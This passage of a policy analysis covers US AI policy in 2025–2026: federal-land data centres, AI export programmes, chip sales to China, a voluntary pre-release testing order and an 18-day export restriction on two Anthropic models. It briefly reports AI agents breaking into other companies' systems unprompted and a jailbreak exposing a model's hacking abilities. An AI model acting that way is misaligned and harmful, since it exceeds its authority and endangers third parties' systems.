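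The Ohio project may not depend much on federal land either. SB Energy's permit applications identify just over 1,000 acres of private land for data centres and power plants, and in August it was unclear whether any of OpenAI's first buildings would be on the government's site. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that filings from October describe further expansion on the surrounding land.

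The Ohio project's power supply is also uncertain. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on more than 9 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. Citing Heatmap News, Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026) says this would be the largest fossil-fuel power plant ever built in the United States, and that the administration was rushing its environmental review. Gearino's *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (2026) reports that analysts saw more pitfalls than promise in the project.

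These announcements don't show how much time the order has saved. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar projects inside and outside the programme, and separate the wait for federal permits from the wait for state permits, grid connections and equipment. They could start with the timetables that the permitting council publishes.

### Neighbours and electricity bills

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. In an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll, about three in five American adults opposed new ones in their area (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). People under 30 were the most opposed. Shortly before the Army offered its nine bases, a veterans' group called for a pause on building data centres on public land.

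SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) relays a press report that officials were using federal land partly to overcome local opposition. The title of WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) suggests that local leaders may have little power to stop a project on a base. States still have some control. Kentucky's utility regulators must approve the Paducah power agreement, and SB Energy needs a permit from Ohio's environmental agency to fill streams and wetlands.

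OpenAI has promised that SB Energy will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and new transmission lines for the Ohio campus, and that other customers won't be billed for any of it. This promise is valuable, but it doesn't cover increases in the market price of electricity. The first 800 megawatts will come mainly from the existing grid. If that extra demand raises the market price, households could pay more even if SB Energy pays for every new line.

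The companies also offer jobs and local spending. OpenAI expects the Ohio project to create 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 long-term ones. The Paducah figures are about 8,000 and 600, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). OpenAI and SB Energy have each pledged $40 million for community projects in Ohio, and OpenAI says it will report every year on hiring, water and energy use.

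### Computing power in a national emergency

The plan recommends that the Defense Department seek agreements with companies for priority access to their computing power in a national emergency. This recommendation received much less attention than the plan's data centre proposals, and Defense One (2025) incorrectly wrote that the plan "grants" the access. Breaking Defense understood the aim as keeping cloud services available to the military in wartime.

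An agreement would have to settle who declares the emergency, how much computing power the military can take, how fast, and at what price. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips to train a new model and another 50,000 to serve customers, and the Pentagon calls for 30,000. The developer could pause the training run, save its progress and resume a few weeks later without its customers noticing. A cloud company with no training run of its own might have to cut off customers, including a frontier developer. In either case, the military could use the chips but would need a separate agreement to use the developer's models.

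The government has had a similar arrangement with airlines for decades, in which they commit aircraft for emergencies and get preference for government business in peacetime. The president can also compel companies to put defence orders first under the Defense Production Act. That law was in the news in February 2026 because of a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic, which *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers. A contract would at least let both sides agree on limits and payment before a crisis.

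It is unclear whether the Pentagon has signed any such agreement, which could be classified or form part of a larger cloud contract. The closest public arrangement is at Fort Bliss and Dugway, where the Army plans to receive computing power in exchange for land. That would not necessarily give it a right to extra capacity elsewhere in a war.

### Should the government have asked for more?

Supporters of the order argue that permits were the bottleneck. In the plan, the White House said the permitting system made it "almost impossible" to build fast enough, while China was expanding its grid rapidly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, attributes delays to lengthy federal rules. The Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, praised the work on permits in the White House's *Wide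 Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). On this view, each new condition would add to the delay.

Some projects do need federal review, and the Ohio plant's was still under way in August 2026, five months after groundbreaking. But a data centre on private land may need no federal environmental review, and OpenAI's Stargate venture was building in Texas before Trump signed the order. Electricity seems to be at least as big a constraint as review. In Ohio, everything beyond the first 800 megawatts depends on new power plants and transmission lines, which take years to build even after every permit is granted.

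The order that Trump revoked shows what the government could have asked for. Under the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the Defense and Energy departments were to lease land for frontier data centres on terms that included:

- following federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including protection of model weights;
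- signing an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site for national security risks;
- disclosing investors, and limiting the role of any that the government considered a security risk;
- paying for the land, the environmental reviews and any transmission lines the site needed;
- buying enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour.

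Biden still wanted construction to start by January 2026 and the sites to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Trump revoked the order before anyone could find out whether this schedule was realistic. The clean power rule could well have caused delays, because wind and solar can't easily match a huge, steady demand every hour. The testing agreement would have taken very little time. Five large developers had signed one voluntarily by May 2026.

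Security would cost more, but designing it into a new building is probably cheaper than adding it later. The government was also offering something companies wanted, which made it a good time to ask for security.

Conditions in federal land leases have two weaknesses. They don't apply to a company that builds on private property, as SB Energy may do in Ohio. And the company that signs the lease may not be the one that trains the models. SB Energy can't give CAISI access to OpenAI's models unless OpenAI agrees, so the government would have to require the leaseholder to pass the duty on to its tenant. Attaching the same conditions to federal loans and grants would cover more projects, but not those that need neither.

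The Army's own offers weaken the argument that speed requires help without conditions. The Army will reject any bid for its nine bases that includes a data centre but no power plant. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. At its first sites, the Army wanted developers to use no more water than they replace. Meeting these demands costs much more than a testing agreement. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that industry was also very interested, submitting 200 proposals in response to an earlier call for ideas that covered data centres among other things.

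There is therefore a stronger case for asking for testing and better protection of model weights than for asking for nothing. That case would weaken if companies turned down good federal sites because of these terms, or if the terms delayed construction by many months. The Army could find out fairly easily whether either would happen, because it has not yet negotiated the leases for the nine bases.

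## Does exporting American AI strengthen or weaken control over it?

Trump attached conditions to the export order that he left out of the data centre order, including rules on who may take part and how they secure what they sell. In the plan, the White House wanted to sell American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" while keeping advanced chips away from adversaries. These aims are compatible in principle, but the administration also spent much of the following year selling advanced chips to China.

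### What a package must contain

Under Executive Order 14320, a full-stack export package has five layers: computing hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Companies apply as a consortium. They name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will own and run the data centres, and list the federal help they want.

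Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, from Dean Ball's newsletter, called this by far the most complex of the three companion orders and described widespread confusion, inside and outside government, over what "the stack" meant. The Commerce Department settled many of the details in its April 2026 call for proposals, in the Federal Register (2026):

- Leadership: an American company with no foreign parent must lead each consortium.
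- Hardware: at least 51% of its value should come from the United States, though a package that falls short can still qualify.
- Models: Americans must own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model from an allied country can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it.
- China: no member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Chinese open-weight models are also ineligible.
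- Security: the consortium must describe how it will protect its software and AI systems, name the cybersecurity standards it will meet, and explain how it complies with export controls.

The department can make an exception that lets a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in packages for its home country. A French developer could therefore provide the model in a package for France.

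The plan had promised deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". But the call doesn't require a frontier developer that joins a consortium to protect its model weights to any particular level, let CAISI test its models or use chips that report their location.

### How a sale would work

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants a system that helps doctors read X-rays. An American diplomat shows the ministry a list of approved packages, and the ministry picks one. The US Trade and Development Agency can then pay for a feasibility study. The Export-Import Bank can lend the ministry money or guarantee a loan, and the International Development Finance Corporation can invest in the data centre or insure it against political risks such as seizure. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee chaired by the secretary of state, coordinates this support. If the chips need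 an export licence, the Commerce Department can prioritise the application.

Approval of a package guarantees none of this help. The department can also support a rival bid, even one from outside the programme.

### Who applied and what the department approved

The Commerce Department launched the programme on 21 October 2025, the last day Trump's order allowed. It asked for public comments and extended the comment period in November at industry's request, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*. Applications opened on 1 April 2026 and closed on 30 June. The department announced in the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) that it had received 78. This was three times what officials had expected, and they worried about having too few staff, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications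 in China Tech Race* (2026).

On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia in the scheme, which it was by then calling the American SI (Super Intelligence) Exports Program. Its timetable had implied that it would decide on all complete applications by about mid-September.

Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake are among the 19 companies that lead the 33 groups (Prokerala, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). Many of these leaders sell cloud services, security or business software. A frontier developer can take part by supplying the model for another company's package. Salesforce's package, for example, runs AI agents on its own models and those of other companies (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to seek support for a single deal, including only the layers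 it needs.

By early December the approved groups had had less than three weeks to sell anything with the programme's help. Much larger sales went ahead without it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A year later it reached an agreement with Qatar's government that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars of chips, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

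Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The November list doesn't dispel that worry, since Microsoft and IBM have sold technology abroad for decades. The programme would make more difference where a buyer can't afford an American system without a federal loan, or where a Chinese supplier already offers cheap finance.

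### The plan's restrictive half

The White House proposed four kinds of restriction alongside the export programme.

The first was to explore using chips' own features to check where they are. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China. Nvidia has built location software of this general kind, which Reuters described in December 2025 as optional for customers.

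The White House also wanted the Commerce Department to work with the intelligence agencies to identify the countries where smugglers divert chips, and then inspect more buyers there. The plan called for new export controls on parts of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restrict the main machines, but a Chinese company that can buy the lasers, valves and other components may be able to build or repair its own.

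Finally, the White House wanted allies to adopt American export controls and not sell China what American companies can't. For allies that refused, it suggested secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

These proposals mostly affect chip companies, equipment makers and data centres. They would also affect a frontier developer that wanted to train or run models abroad.

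### Selling advanced chips to China

America's AI Action Plan treats keeping advanced computing from adversaries as a matter of national security. But nine days before the plan was published, Nvidia had announced that it would get licences to sell its H20 chip to China.

| Date | Chips | Decision and terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | The administration requires a licence, which halts sales to China |
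| July–August 2025 | Nvidia H20 | The administration agrees to grant licences; Nvidia agrees to give the government 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Nvidia H200 | Trump allows sales to approved buyers, with a 25% tariff, testing in the United States and a limit of half the volume sold to American customers |
| 31 May 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell, AMD MI350X | The Commerce Department confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too |
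| 16 November 2026 | Advanced AI chips | A new rule restricts sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| 17 November 2026 | H200 and other licensed Nvidia chips of its generation | Nvidia says it has stopped shipments to China |

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier export limits. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20, though still two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also sought permission to sell China the newer Blackwell chips, but the administration refused, according to the Taiwanese report *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* (黃, 2026). *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) explained that the H200s passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the tariff.

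Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in its last quarter before the halt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. The sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, but that many chips could make a large difference to a few Chinese developers that are short of computing power.

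Nvidia itself decided to stop selling AI chips to China. Washington still allowed the sales, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026), and the company gave no specific reason for stopping. *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (PBS News, 2026) reported that Huang had resigned on 12 November. Technopolis News linked the resignation partly to his relationship with the head of a company under investigation over chip smuggling. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was causing major changes in its market. Nvidia could presumably resume sales while the permission lasts, so the halt is weak evidence of a lasting change in government policy.

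### Closing the gaps

America's AI Action Plan focuses mainly on chips that end up in the wrong country. But a Chinese company can also rent chips that sit legally in a Malaysian data centre, and a location check would not detect this.

The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or stop. Exporters, data centres and chip factories must all investigate who owns their customers.

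The bureau will consider applications case by case, so this isn't a complete ban. It also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. That exemption may be hard to police, because a company could later use the same chips to train a language model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high. American companies are exempt if they report what they ship, which gives them an advantage over local data centres. The administration can impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, much as the plan suggested for uncooperative allies.

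Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The Commerce Department had also addressed a related problem in May by confirming the rule on Chinese subsidiaries. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an enforcement gap may have let those subsidiaries buy chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that the gap existed.

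The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to require licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had never enforced it. The new rule spares most buyers the paperwork, but smugglers can move to a country that isn't on the list. The commerce secretary can add countries under the rule, but this will help only if officials notice the move in time.

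Several bills in Congress would go further than the plan or limit the president's discretion:

- The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. The plan only proposed exploring them.
- The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in a defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version.
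- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to computing power that foreigners rent over the internet. The November rule reaches some of the same activity through conditions on chips.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block some chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales. A House committee approved it in January 2026, soon after Trump permitted the H200 sales.

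### Does dependence give Washington influence?

Supporters of exports argue that if the United States refuses to sell AI chips and models, other countries will buy them from Chinese companies. A country that depends on American technology has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Export revenue also helps American companies pay for the next generation of chips and models.

Huang extended this argument to China, saying in April 2026 that conceding its market was a disservice to the United States. The argument is much weaker for China than for allies, because China is building its own chip industry and wants to end its dependence on American chips. Selling it those chips may only help its developers while that industry catches up. In August 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests they saw the risk of relying on it.

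Opponents argue that exports weaken control because chips and models are hard to supervise once they leave the country. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Opponents also think the H200 sales wasted bargaining power, because American diplomats will find it harder to persuade the Netherlands or Japan to stop selling chipmaking parts to China if Nvidia is selling finished chips there.

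Much depends on what exactly the buyer gets.

| Export | Control that remains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | The developer can cut off the customer | The customer resells access or distils the model |
| Computing power in an American-run data centre | The operator can end the service | A customer hides who owns it |
| Chips the buyer owns | The United States can withhold new chips and support | The buyer moves the chips or rents them to a Chinese company |
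| An open-weight model | Almost none | Anyone can copy it |

Selling access to computing power is safer than selling chips, because a foreign government that rents from an American company could lose access within hours, while one that owns its chips can use them for years. But buyers know this, and if Washington often threatened to cut customers off, more of them would insist on owning their chips or would buy from a second supplier. Washington can also control models directly, as it did in June 2026 when it required export licences for Anthropic's models.

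The supporters seem to be right about exports to allies, as long as American companies run the data centres and know their customers. The November rule favours that arrangement, but the export programme doesn't require it. The opponents have the better argument about exports to China.

### Where the developers differ

Anthropic has pushed hardest for limits on chip exports. It asked for tighter controls before the plan was released, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. OpenAI put more emphasis on spreading American AI. In March 2025 it told the White House that export policy should encourage other countries to adopt American systems, and that May it announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi with G42 and other partners.

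The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than it sounds. Anthropic also sells its models abroad, and it accepted investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China. They differ more over how much computing power to build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, whose government is close to Washington but also has ties to Beijing.

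Commercial interests explain some of the other positions. Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have helped them get scarce chips. Nvidia opposed it because it would have limited whom Nvidia could sell to. Anthropic also supported the act, and it too needs as many chips as it can get.

### What data would settle it

The government could measure diversion by choosing chips at random from export records and checking that each one was where the buyer said it was. If inspectors checked 300 chips and found every one, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing. That might not be reassuring for a very large sale. If Qatar bought $20 billion of chips at $40,000 each, 1% would be 5,000 chips.

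Inspectors would also need data centres' customer records, since a chip in an approved data centre can still serve a company that shouldn't have access to it. The most useful figure would be the share of computing time that went to companies with Chinese owners. If that share stayed very small after the 90-day deadline in February 2027, the case against exports would be much weaker. A large share would suggest that rules based on checking customers don't work.

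Adoption is harder to judge, because a sale might have happened without the programme. Researchers could compare countries where the government promoted packages with similar countries where it didn't, and record which buyers had a serious Chinese offer. They should also count what Washington got in return, such as an ally's agreement to restrict chipmaking parts or close a smuggling route. If heavy buyers of American AI were no more likely than other countries to make such agreements, their dependence would be bringing the United States revenue but little influence.

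## Did government control tighten after all?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone in response. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that lets the government examine powerful models before release if their developers agree. The July 2025 plan proposed neither measure. By December 2026 officials were far more involved in the release of frontier models than the plan had suggested, though nearly everything they asked of developers was still voluntary.

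### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could autonomously exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications. It gave several dozen organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more, the White House objected. Officials cited national security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second reason suggests that they wanted the model for the government's own use, as well as to keep it from people who might misuse it. It was unclear what legal power they had to limit access.

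National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's office met twice with technology companies and trade groups in late April. It was also discussing a rule that would have the Pentagon lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The next day CAISI announced testing agreements with three more developers, which Axios called a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first.

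### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters he wouldn't risk America's lead over China and everyone else (Fortune, 2026). The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. PPC Land (2026) reported that the delay followed objections from the industry and from David Sacks, who had already left his White House post.

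Trump signed a new version on 2 June, with a limit of 30 days. Apart from that cut, officials changed little of substance, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model".
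2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The aim is to let defenders, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, use the model early.

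The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. News reports often wrongly describe it as 30 days before public release.

A developer can decline every step. Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorises a compulsory licence or "preclearance" for new models. That limit applies only to this section. Officials keep the powers Congress has given them in other laws, and those powers soon mattered a great deal.

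The order covers fewer risks than the plan. The plan asked for evaluations of chemical and biological risks as well as hacking, but the order would cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus only if the model was also very good at hacking. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the offices to be consulted.

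According to PPC Land, the order rests on the same idea as Biden's, that the government should see powerful models before the public does. But the legal methods differ. Biden's order required companies to report on their models and gave the government no right to use them, while Trump's asks for access to the models themselves and requires nothing.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed several weaknesses in the order. A major developer might not take part, the threshold might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Gathering sensitive details of frontier models in federal systems would also give spies a new target, and the order came with no new money.

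Three days after the order, Trump issued a related national security memorandum. He told the military and intelligence agencies to make the best commercial models widely available to their staff, and to work with companies to secure data centres and advanced AI.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was a public version of Mythos 5, the company's newest Mythos model, and had extra safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

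On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company would need a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to comply. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide.

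Lutnick explained that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials also told Anthropic they knew of a jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find.

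More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter two days later. Their support suggests that the shutdown hurt defenders, but it doesn't establish what the jailbreak could do, and the government has not published its technical evidence. CAISI's tests had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to the earlier Mythos Preview in hacking ability, but Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were newer models, so those scores can't show whether Anthropic's rivals deserved the same treatment.

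In its statement on 12 June, quoted by S&P Global (2026), Anthropic said officials should be able to "block unsafe deployments" under a statute with a fair and transparent process, but objected that this action had neither.

### How the controls ended

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, he allowed certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On the same day, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners whose names were shared with officials. The developer called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release.

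The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, but Anthropic announced several things that it would do:

- It added classifiers, which are automated filters, to block more hacking tasks. For a time, they would also divert some ordinary programming work to an older model, Opus 4.8.
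- It would give the government access to models and safeguards before release, share information on jailbreaks and misuse, and set aside resources for joint research.
- It was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is and how a developer should respond.

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That sounds much like the preclearance that the June order did not authorise.

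### Did the department have the power?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies. This one relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that allows controls where goods might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Reuters cited an export control expert who said the department had never used the Act's interim-control power before.

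The central dispute is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto types a question to Fable 5, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls and only the answer crosses the border. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to regulate remote access.

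Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers two arguments the government might make in response. The first is that access amounts to handing over the technology, because distillation lets a user extract a model's abilities. But a programmer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, and export rules still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The second argument is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a restricted item. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no such item.

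The argument from distillation looks stronger now than it did in June. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5, as federal agencies reported in September, then some of Fable 5's abilities left the country through ordinary access, though whether that makes every answer an export is a separate legal question.

The letter's scope is harder to defend. The regulation on military intelligence covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick also cut off users in Canada and Britain. A narrower letter would have been easier to defend. It might have changed little, though, because American developers already restrict access from China, and Chinese companies get around those limits through resellers.

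Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the 2018 law requires for new technology controls. In their letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models, including open-weight ones, by the same standard. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law.

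Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said there had been no review by other agencies and none was required. He declined to confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

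That answer could make voluntary testing harder. Developers give CAISI access partly because it has no power over them. If CAISI's work can lead its own department to require a licence within days, a cautious company may share less with it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate need for a ruling, but the government did not give up its claim that it could impose them.

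### A framework that only some companies can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary testing scheme in the June order. An official said they met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was meant to cover confidentiality, protection of the companies' intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners.

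Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the framework. The administration would not publish it, although the order classifies the hacking benchmark and not the framework. An official told Axios that unclassified material was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that this left American allies, researchers and companies outside the process guessing.

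The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported that Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, had sued several agencies to get it. The government then released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two White House officials involved in the discussions.

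It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer or a foreign government that knew the exact tasks could train a model to pass or fail them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on confidentiality or on who gets early access. A trusted partner may use a powerful model weeks before its competitors, so being chosen can be worth a lot of money, and outsiders can't check whether officials choose partners fairly.

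### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September officials also had to deal with reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems without anyone telling them to. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

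On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder Elon Musk. Each company would set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from unintentionally hacking others, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

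Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its scope and enforcement were unclear when *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) was published. Some of the companies were already doing parts of what they promised. None of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe requires a company to show its audits to the government, but the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Earlier the same day, Trump had promised neither to limit AI development nor to support calls for "guardrails".

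Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its job is to coordinate federal work on AI.

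The group started work in mid-October and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports a deadline that would fall in February 2027. The task force can't fine anyone itself, so one of its members' agencies would have to act under an existing law. The Federal Trade Commission might do so if a company deceived its customers about an incident.

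Outside experts mostly doubted that the companies' promises alone would be enough. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work only if the government and others take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

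Over the year, responsibility for frontier models had moved from a civilian standards agency towards the intelligence agencies and the president's staff, and by November CAISI's employees were informally reporting to that staff, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### What the scenarios predicted and what existed

The table compares the tools of control in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* with the plan and with the position in December 2026.

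| Tool in the scenarios | The plan, July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts that make the military a partner in development | Wider military use of AI | Ordinary purchases, and an instruction to give national security staff the best commercial models; the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February |
| Compelled security | Offers of help; standards for the government's own secure data centres | Still offers of help, with no required level |
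| Vetting and surveillance of staff | A warning about insiders | No general rule; in June, Anthropic's foreign staff briefly needed a licence to use its new models |
| Limits on release | Voluntary tests | Voluntary access for up to 30 days; an 18-day export restriction on two models, since withdrawn |
| Emergency powers over computing | Voluntary agreements on priority access | No known use |
| Official role in management | None | None; the new task force sits outside the companies |
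| Merger of leading developers | None | None |

Limits on release changed the most, and the scenarios were least helpful there. In *AI 2027*, no agency intervenes even when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027. In reality, the US government interrupted a release more than a year before that date, over a less alarming fault.

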